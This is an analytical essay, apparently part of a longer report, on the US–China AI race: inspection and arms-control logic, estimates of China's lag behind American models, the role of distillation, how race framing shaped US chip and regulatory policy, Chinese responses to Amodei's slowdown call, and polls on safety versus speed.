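Monitoring can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the numbers from the case for racing, mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 4. If a state cheats and its rival finds out in time, both race and the cheater gets only 2, so cheating is worthwhile only if the rival would miss it more than half the time. But if racing alone is worth 100, the rival has to catch cheating about 99% of the time to deter it. People who believe in a huge, winner-takes-all prize are therefore consistent in dismissing treaties, while people who expect a smaller prize can reasonably accept imperfect inspections.

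Arms control often fails because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating can also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman note that it works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. They think AI in general doesn't meet these conditions but a superintelligence project would, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

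That assumption was easier to make in December 2024 than it is now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, and the companies doing this also sell their models to the public. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its computers are being used to write customers' emails or design the next model. Inspectors would probably have to work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes for American ones, and neither government seems likely to welcome the other's inspectors.

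Rendall and colleagues suggest that if a country discovers how to keep advanced AI under control, it could give the method to its rivals, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This form of cooperation needs no inspections, and each country benefits if the others keep control of their AI. The risk, as in the two-firm example, is that making a fast project safer also makes racing more attractive.

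## How far is China behind the United States, and is it running the same race?

Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year American lead over China would leave time to pause for safety, but a two-month lead would not. The actual lead is probably six to nine months. Chinese developers have stayed that close partly by learning from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the United States did. It is less clear that their government is pursuing the same goal.

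### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by how long ago an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

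Estimates for particular models vary more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed the same model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3.

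| Estimate by | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| scaling01, July 2026, on Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The two governments disagree about both the size of the gap and whether it is growing. CAISI thinks it is widening, while the British institute thinks it has narrowed from the six to ten months it estimated for most of 2025. Much of the disagreement probably comes from using different tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was much weaker at abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software.

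How far the Chinese model Kimi K3 appears to trail its American rivals depends heavily on the tests used. K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its release in July. It also did well on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. For someone who mainly fears AI-assisted hacking, the gap is therefore larger than the headline figure suggests.

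Claims that China has almost caught up often cite a percentage gap rather than a time lag. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models. A gap that small can still take months to close if scores are bunched together, and one new release can widen it again. The Chinese model K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By early December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, although part of that difference comes from changes to the index.

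All these comparisons use release dates. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis that puts China six to seven months behind. It suggests adding about two months, because American companies often wait a while before releasing their best models and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

These estimates also measure how long China took to match past American models. For someone considering a pause, it is more useful to know how long China would need to match today's, which may be longer. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, in March 2027, a gap of 11 months, even though K3 was only about five months behind by the usual measure. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted in June that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year,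 according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Zhipu has since fallen behind schedule. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that its GLM-5.5, which was due in November, may slip into 2027 because new American rules restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### Riding behind the leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who is *drafting*, or riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes much less effort. The best-known form of drafting in AI is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was reporting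 that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Distillation saves money because a follower can train on a leading model's solutions and skip much of the search for them. The leading companies now improve their models largely by trial and error, letting a model try many solutions to a hard problem, which takes enormous computing power. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

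A company that is a few months behind has other advantages. It knows which research directions worked, and it can buy the same specialised training data for much less once it is no longer new. It can also read what American researchers publish, hire people who know things that haven't been published, or benefit from theft.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation. Since 16 times is four doublings, each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead, and distillation helps China as much as two doublings would. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes this as equivalent to giving China four times as many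 chips. ChinaTalk adds IFP's 6.5 months to the present gap to get its figure of 13 to 14 months for a China that couldn't follow American work.

I would treat the 6.5-month figure as a rough guess. IFP based it partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows how unreliable such evidence is. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 model cut the computing power needed several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. The results also depend heavily on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

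Other estimates of the gap differ widely. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a panel speaker from an American developer put the present lead at six to nine months and said it could be around 18. That speaker had a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

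Chinese developers also make discoveries. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that distillation doesn't fully explain their progress, and pointed to their published research. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to a new architecture and denies that distillation was responsible. Epoch still doubts that invention can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, because testing new ideas also takes computing power and richer companies can copy whatever poorer ones publish.

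### If the United States slowed down

A common fear is that if the United States slowed down, China would keep its current pace and overtake it. ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down and concludes that the United States would probably keep its lead under either.

In the first, the government limits what developers put into their models, such as their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects these limits to erase much of the lead but not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of the chips slows progress relatively little. The table illustrates this with IFP's figures. It assumes that the rule of 3.25 months per doubling continues to hold, and it treats distillation in two ways, since nobody knows whether it is worth a fixed number of months or closes a fixed share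 of the gap.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead without distillation | If distillation is worth 6.5 months | If distillation halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.3 months |

American companies could thus give up half their computing power and still be three to five months ahead, but giving up three quarters might eliminate their lead. China would gain just as much by doubling its supply of chips, so the result depends on China remaining short of them. The table also doesn't show how much a limit on automated research would reduce the lead. If AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's work, as METR's findings suggest it may have, giving up that speedup could reduce the lead more than giving up chips.

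In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it, so Chinese developers wait longer for new models to learn from. Suppose the best unreleased American model is nine months ahead of China, the best released one is seven months ahead, and companies delay each release by six more months. If the wait didn't slow Chinese developers, the best released American model would be only one month ahead, but the best unreleased one would still be nine months ahead. If the wait set them back the full six months, the leads would be seven months for the released model and 15 for the unreleased one. ChinaTalk therefore expects delays to preserve the unreleased models' lead and perhaps widen it.

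To the public, though, China might seem to be catching up. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so strong in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back better models. Release delays also don't slow capability growth inside the companies. They would lengthen the time in which a few people have a much stronger model than anyone else, which Davidson and his co-authors describe as one route to a coup.

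Both scenarios assume that China still depends on copying American models. That is changing, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' detailed reasoning and try to block suspicious accounts. Anthropic says these measures have cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, the American lead should grow, and delaying releases would add less to it because there would be less copying left to prevent. Coding will be the hardest ability to protect, because customers have to see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and a rival can check that code by running it.

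Chinese commentators doubt that Americans who talk about slowing down mean it. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that "no company will actually slow down" and that each wants the others to. If ChinaTalk's conclusion is right, the United States could slow down for a while without an agreement, so it wouldn't need China's trust.

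### Six reasons to think China is catching up

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, kept hearing in Washington that the United States should get further ahead before it slows down, but nobody could tell her how far would be enough. She thinks people discount the measured gap because they suspect China has some other advantage, and she lists six: talent, electricity, data, commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy. In her view these are either unimportant to progress at the frontier or based on misunderstandings.

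Some well-known researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips to experiment with. Her figures describe people who had already moved, however, and the Stanford report found that the flow of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. That could hurt American laboratories later even if few people leave. Qian replies that this is too slow to matter during a slowdown, which seems right if the slowdown lasts a year or two.

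China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it. Qian also notes that China has less electricity per person, but this isn't very relevant because data centres need spare power. Her stronger point is that electricity can't replace chips. The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

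China's surveillance system and huge internet companies may give it less of an advantage in data than they seem to. Developers everywhere begin by training on much the same public internet, of which Chinese-language pages make up about 1.1%, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share their private data. Progress also depends increasingly on the later stages of training, which need specialised exercises more than raw text. Those stages used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and were projected to use 55% by late 2026. Chinese laboratories still buy some of these exercises abroad.

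The other three claims are about what happens after someone has built a model, and Qian objects to using them as evidence about who can build the best one. The case for Chinese commercial success is weak anyway, since the country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Chinese open-weight models are popular, and four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. But, as Epoch points out, most people who use Claude don't use it through OpenRouter, so its rankings exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market.

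The last claim, that China is better at putting AI to use, is the hardest to dismiss. Qian is right that factory robots won't help China train a better model during an American pause. But a country might gain more from a slightly worse model in every factory than from the best model in a few offices, in which case the gap between the two countries' best models would be the wrong thing to measure.

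### What China says it wants

The Chinese government has set targets for both leading in AI and using it. Its 2017 plan, which alarmed Musk, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 focuses more on adoption. It aims for more than 70% adoption of applications such as AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services.

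Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes a similar division in practice. American companies, which rely on private investment, lead in large models and agents, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots. Chinese policymakers also have strong reasons to want chips that don't depend on foreign suppliers.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains Chinese policy as a "fast follow" strategy. China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models a year or two behind in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into factories, drones and missiles first. The essay infers from this tolerance for delay that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. That may be true, but a government that badly wanted superintelligence and couldn't get enough chips would have to act in much the same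 way. Epoch sees signs of a stronger push towards AGI in China's latest Five-Year Plan.

Some Chinese developers openly want AGI or more. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek to pursue it after ChatGPT persuaded him that language models were a good bet, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. In 2024 he warned that without more originality "China will forever be a follower." Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that his company was working towards superintelligence. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, reportedly partly out of fear of the White House and partly because copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

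At least some Chinese companies are in the same race as OpenAI and Anthropic, while their government has spread its effort more widely. The government could change its approach quickly, particularly if an American project showed that superintelligence was close.

### Is there a finish line?

The United States and China may each lead in different parts of AI, with neither winning overall. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, predicts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". He expects American companies to keep the best models and most of the computing power (they control about 70%, and China 10%), while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines. Kahl wrote in January, after President Trump had agreed to let China buy one of Nvidia's better chips, and he thought the sales would make this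 outcome more likely. Beijing then told its companies to hold off buying, and Washington has since restricted their access to chips abroad, so China may end up weaker in frontier AI than he expected. His forecast for robots and factories depends much less on those sales.

Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because military AI has no obvious end point, unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing. A country could win for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Otherwise the loser keeps working and catches up. Stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips have stayed exclusive for decades because they depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. But knowledge about AI spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs, so when the leader speeds up, the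 follower does too.

People who expect recursive self-improvement to work well think a lead of months could still be decisive. Anthropic argues that if the United States acts now against distillation and the evasion of chip controls, it could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months just as AI begins to speed up its own development. Epoch is more cautious but agrees that automated research could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stays the same, because companies with more chips can run more automated researchers.

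Automated research could also weaken Arbel and Tokson's argument about leaks. Chinese developers learn mostly from models that American companies sell. A company that used its best model only to build the next one would give them much less to copy, so they would have to rely on spies, gossip and their own ideas. A seven-month lead might then be enough for the company to get much further ahead, unless diminishing returns or hardware shortages slowed it down. Chinese developers say AI is already speeding up their research too.

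## How does talk of a national race change AI policy?

China's leaders may not be aiming for superintelligence, but American officials mostly talk as if the two countries were in the same race. *Race framing* means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. American politicians and companies have used it to argue both for restricting chip sales to China and for allowing them, so the framing alone can't determine policy.

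Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Talk of a race probably drove a decision if officials accepted a consequence they would otherwise have avoided, such as angering a powerful industry, but probably only justified it if the decision's backers already wanted the same thing for other reasons.

### How the framing spread

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China published its plan to lead by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch."

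In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that either an actual race or talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and governments were announcing ambitious goals. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the "arms race" story misjudged the risks of AI and created new ones. In 2023, the British institute Chatham House listed the race between states among four assumptions of AI policy that it wanted governments to question.

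In 2021 a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Its AI budget request rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. After ChatGPT appeared, senior Biden officials began to worry that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". The plan compares AI to the space race and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win", as quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, and Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing.

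### What companies ask for

Technology companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told senators in 2018 that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted work on facial recognition. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta made a similar argument in advertisements against state laws in 2025.

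Transformer found that OpenAI's advice to the government on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Whether AI companies should pay American writers for that material is a domestic dispute about money, but talk of a race makes the writers' claim look like a threat to national security. Chinese developers may well gain something by ignoring copyright, but even the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in 2025 over pirated books was small compared with what the industry spends on data centres.

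Companies disagree about how to win the race. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models, wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position would help the company's own business, but that doesn't prove that either company is insincere. In 2024, when Chinese models were much less of a commercial threat to Anthropic, its CEO, Dario Amodei, described a strategy of restricting rivals' access to chips.

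The critics have interests and connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's chip policy. Much of the criticism also comes from one researcher, Ó hÉigeartaigh, so these sources represent fewer independent opinions than they seem to. He co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the forthcoming one on which Transformer's article is based. He is also the critic quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), where he calls the race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and says the real race to AGI is between American companies.

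### Overriding state laws

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, saying America should beat China by outracing it in innovation, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". He then backed a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

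In December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress. The order's first argument was that America was in a race with adversaries and that its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. Its other arguments were that 50 different sets of state rules were expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states wanted to force ideological bias into models.

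The last two complaints would be just as strong if China had no AI industry, and companies had been making the first of those two for years. The race argument is also weak on its merits. China itself has required companies to register public chatbots with regulators since 2023. California's main law on frontier models, passed in 2025, mostly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The leading companies were already publishing frameworks, so it is hard to see how the law could make the United States lose its lead.

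Race framing therefore seems to have justified this decision more than it drove it. It also persuaded fewer people than its critics suggest. Ninety-nine senators were not persuaded, although Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. California's governor did veto SB 1047, but he said he objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of their use, and he signed the milder law a year later.

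### Restricting chips, then selling them

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, saying that China was using such chips for weapons and surveillance. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in the most important technologies. The controls cost Nvidia and other American companies a great deal of revenue. The administration kept tightening them over the industry's objections, which is good evidence that officials believed what they were saying.

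The officials behind the first controls didn't necessarily all believe in a race to AGI. ChatGPT's release was still a month away, and military rivalry between the United States and China was enough to explain the controls. Transformer traces part of the policy to a few officials who were already worried about AGI, a worry that spread after ChatGPT came out. By January 2025, Axios reported that the administration had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch."

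On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of "selling out" national security (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*). But Trump's supporters also said they were trying to win. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

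The two sides disagree about what the race is for. If the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, each extra chip in China is dangerous, because Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. If AGI is a long way off, the race is for customers, and refusing to sell to a large market gives that market to a competitor. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong."

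The same thing happens with other policies.

| Policy | How it could help America win | How it could help China win |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips to China | Chinese developers stay dependent on American suppliers | Chinese developers get the computing power they lack |
| Releasing the weights of American models | Other countries build on American models instead of Chinese ones | Chinese developers build on them too |
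| Slowing American development | Developers can use a protected lead to make AI safe | Chinese developers catch up |

Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China was probably limited by talk of a race more than caused by it. He still kept Nvidia's newest chips out of China, which makes sense only if he wanted to protect a lead. But the H200 sale also had commercial attractions unrelated to a race. Nvidia had lobbied for it, and Trump promised jobs and revenue. He can't have thought these particular chips would decide a race for world dominance, because a 25% fee would be poor compensation for losing it.

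Export controls were designed to hold back China, but when the government applied them to models as well, Americans and their allies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), the government had told Anthropic to stop only foreign nationals from using the two models, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both offline everywhere.

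### Refusing to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the government rejected the idea within days. Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give up the competitive edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said companies should answer for what they build but that staying ahead was important. He had already warned that "nothing else will matter" if China took the lead, according to 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"*.

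Trump and Johnson each gave a second reason for opposing a slowdown that doesn't depend on China. Trump thought the dangers were exaggerated, and Johnson trusted companies to regulate themselves without the government stepping in, so both would probably have opposed a slowdown even without a rival. Bessent's position depends more on the race, because he accepted that the companies needed to be held to account.

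The officials were also arguing against a moratorium, which Amodei himself opposes. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had tried to answer the China objection in advance by asking the government not to sell China "powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment". If the officials were mainly worried about losing the lead, they might have asked whether these measures would protect it. Instead, the government turned to self-regulation, and at the end of September the leading companies signed a White House accord based on it, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

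Talk of a race with China seems to have influenced Amodei's proposal more than it influenced the government's answer. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too. His plan to make American companies more careful therefore included measures to hold China back, and Chinese commentators paid most attention to those measures.

### How Chinese commentators read it

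Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, responded the next day in a Chinese-language commentary. The commentary accepted that AI brings dangers, including loss of control, and that they are a problem for all of humanity. But it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". It said he wanted to strangle China's AI industry first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards, and that his real purpose was to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of global AI governance.

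The newspaper had a point about the order of events. Amodei had written that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) also quoted. The commentary was less fair about the measures. It listed three forms of containment: the ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, the crackdown on distillation, and protection against the theft of model weights. But any company would want to protect its model weights from theft, whichever country the thieves came from.

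Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had described this kind of reaction more generally in *Beyond the AI Race*, which argues that race talk encourages policymakers to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as attacks, and that each side's response then confirms the other's suspicions. She thinks AI makes such misunderstandings more dangerous, because a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack and leave little time to find out which it was. But when Global Times asked her about Amodei's essay, she said that he was partly trying to protect his company from cheap Chinese models. Her explanation may be right, but it also shows how hard it is to accept a rival's safety proposal as sincere, even for someone who has warned about mistrust.

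Other Chinese commentators made much the same criticism as Transformer. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that once people think a company's technology will decide a national contest, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its political importance and valuation.

Chinese officials also use the language of rivalry. On the day Global Times accused Amodei of following a Cold War script, China's internet regulator used its official account to publish a text by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who called AI a new field of "great-power rivalry". Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, claims that "US-associated actors" constructed the story of a race to superintelligence almost by themselves. That may still be correct, because Chen was describing a competition for power, not a race to superintelligence. But an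 American official reading him could easily miss the difference.

### One side's words as the other's evidence

Talk of a race can become self-fulfilling because each government looks for evidence of the other's intentions. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how American companies, trying to persuade Washington, warn that the country that loses will be permanently subject to the winner. Beijing hears this warning too. If Chinese leaders believe it, they have reason to do whatever it takes to catch up, or to stop the leader by disrupting the supply of advanced chips, perhaps even by attacking Taiwan. American companies can then cite either response as proof that they were right.

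In one small example from spring 2026, Chinese state media reported on how much electricity American data centres use. The Washington Free Beacon called the reports propaganda, and the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project cited the Free Beacon's article to argue that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), Samm Sacks says Chinese media were probably exploiting an existing American argument rather than starting one.

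The magazine WIRED reported that a group linked to major technology investors was offering American influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* cited these offers, an American intelligence report and several congressional hearings as proof of a coordinated effort to spread fear of China.

Words may be weaker evidence than actions, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese analysts see a 50% chance that Washington wants to keep China permanently behind. They think a government with that aim would talk about winning the race 90% of the time, and one without it 60% of the time, because such talk is popular at home. Hearing the talk raises their estimate only to 60%. They also think a government with that aim would restrict chips 80% of the time, and one without it only 20%.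 The restrictions alone would raise their estimate to 80%, and the restrictions and the talk together to about 86%. Silence would change their estimate more than talk does, because they expect it 10% of the time from a government with that aim and 40% of the time from one without it. If Washington restricted chips but never talked about a race, their estimate would be 50%. If they dismissed the silence as a trick, it would stay at 80%.

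It is also uncertain how much race talk has changed Chinese policy. Werner presents the $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024 as part of the country's response to American restrictions. But it was China's third such fund in a decade, and the first two came before the 2022 controls. Race talk and chip controls probably strengthened a policy that China already had.

Race framing does more obvious harm to people who argue for caution. In both China and the United States, they risk looking disloyal if they agree with foreigners about a danger. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but something similar happened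 in Washington the following spring, when critics accused Senator Bernie Sanders of helping Chinese propaganda after he invited two Chinese scholars to a panel on the dangers of AI.

### What defenders of the framing get right

The United States and China would still be rivals if nobody used the word "race". James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the competition is plainly real, because China believes it has to surpass the United States and neither government is willing to compromise. But he calls the phrase "AI arms race" intellectually lazy and says that people who use it usually want more spending.

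Some Chinese scholars want their government to compete harder. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di urges it to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He thinks the American pursuit of superintelligence is a bubble, so the race he has in mind is for adoption, but American companies would still lose customers. On the American side, Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise told Congress that China is "running several different AI races". He recommended export controls, help for data centre construction and support for open models. These measures respond to particular Chinese strengths, and people can support them without believing that one country will win everything.

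Describing AI as a national race has also raised money that other arguments probably wouldn't have. Werner, who thinks this framing is dangerous, calls it essentially the only way to get both American parties to support large public investments. In 2022, competition with China helped persuade Congress to spend more than $50 billion on chipmaking and research. The Action Plan promised faster connections to the electricity grid and stronger security. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. Someone who cares mainly about safety might reasonably accept talk of a race in return for that research.

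The internet and satellite navigation both began as American military projects during the Cold War, and became useful to everyone only after the government opened them up. Scott offers them as examples of what countries achieve by working together, but rivalry can evidently lead a government to fund technology that the whole world later shares.

Talk of a race is much less useful for building support for restraint. A politician who wins money for data centres by promising to beat China will find it awkward to tell voters later that the data centres should slow down. Xiao suggests that the two countries keep competing over what AI can do while cooperating on its dangers, starting with small steps such as comparing safety tests and agreeing on what technical terms mean. These steps would not require either government to give up its lead or its hope of gaining one.

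## What does the public think of the AI race?

American politicians who reject a slowdown usually argue that China would overtake the United States. Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters ask them to choose between safety and speed, most choose safety. That majority tends to shrink when pollsters add that caution could let a rival take the lead. Researchers have hardly tested whether talk of a race has changed anyone's mind.

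### Choosing between safety and speed

Reuters/Ipsos put the choice to 1,277 American adults in an online poll that ended on 20 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Gallup asked a similar question in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group chaired by Eric Schmidt that wants America to win its technological competition with China (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Fox News surveyed registered voters (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and the polling company Public First surveyed British adults in 2024.

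| Poll | Cautious choice | Fast choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the US | Develop it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
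| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure safe and responsible development | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| Public First, UK, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if countries like China take the lead | Stay at the technological frontier | 43% to 39% |

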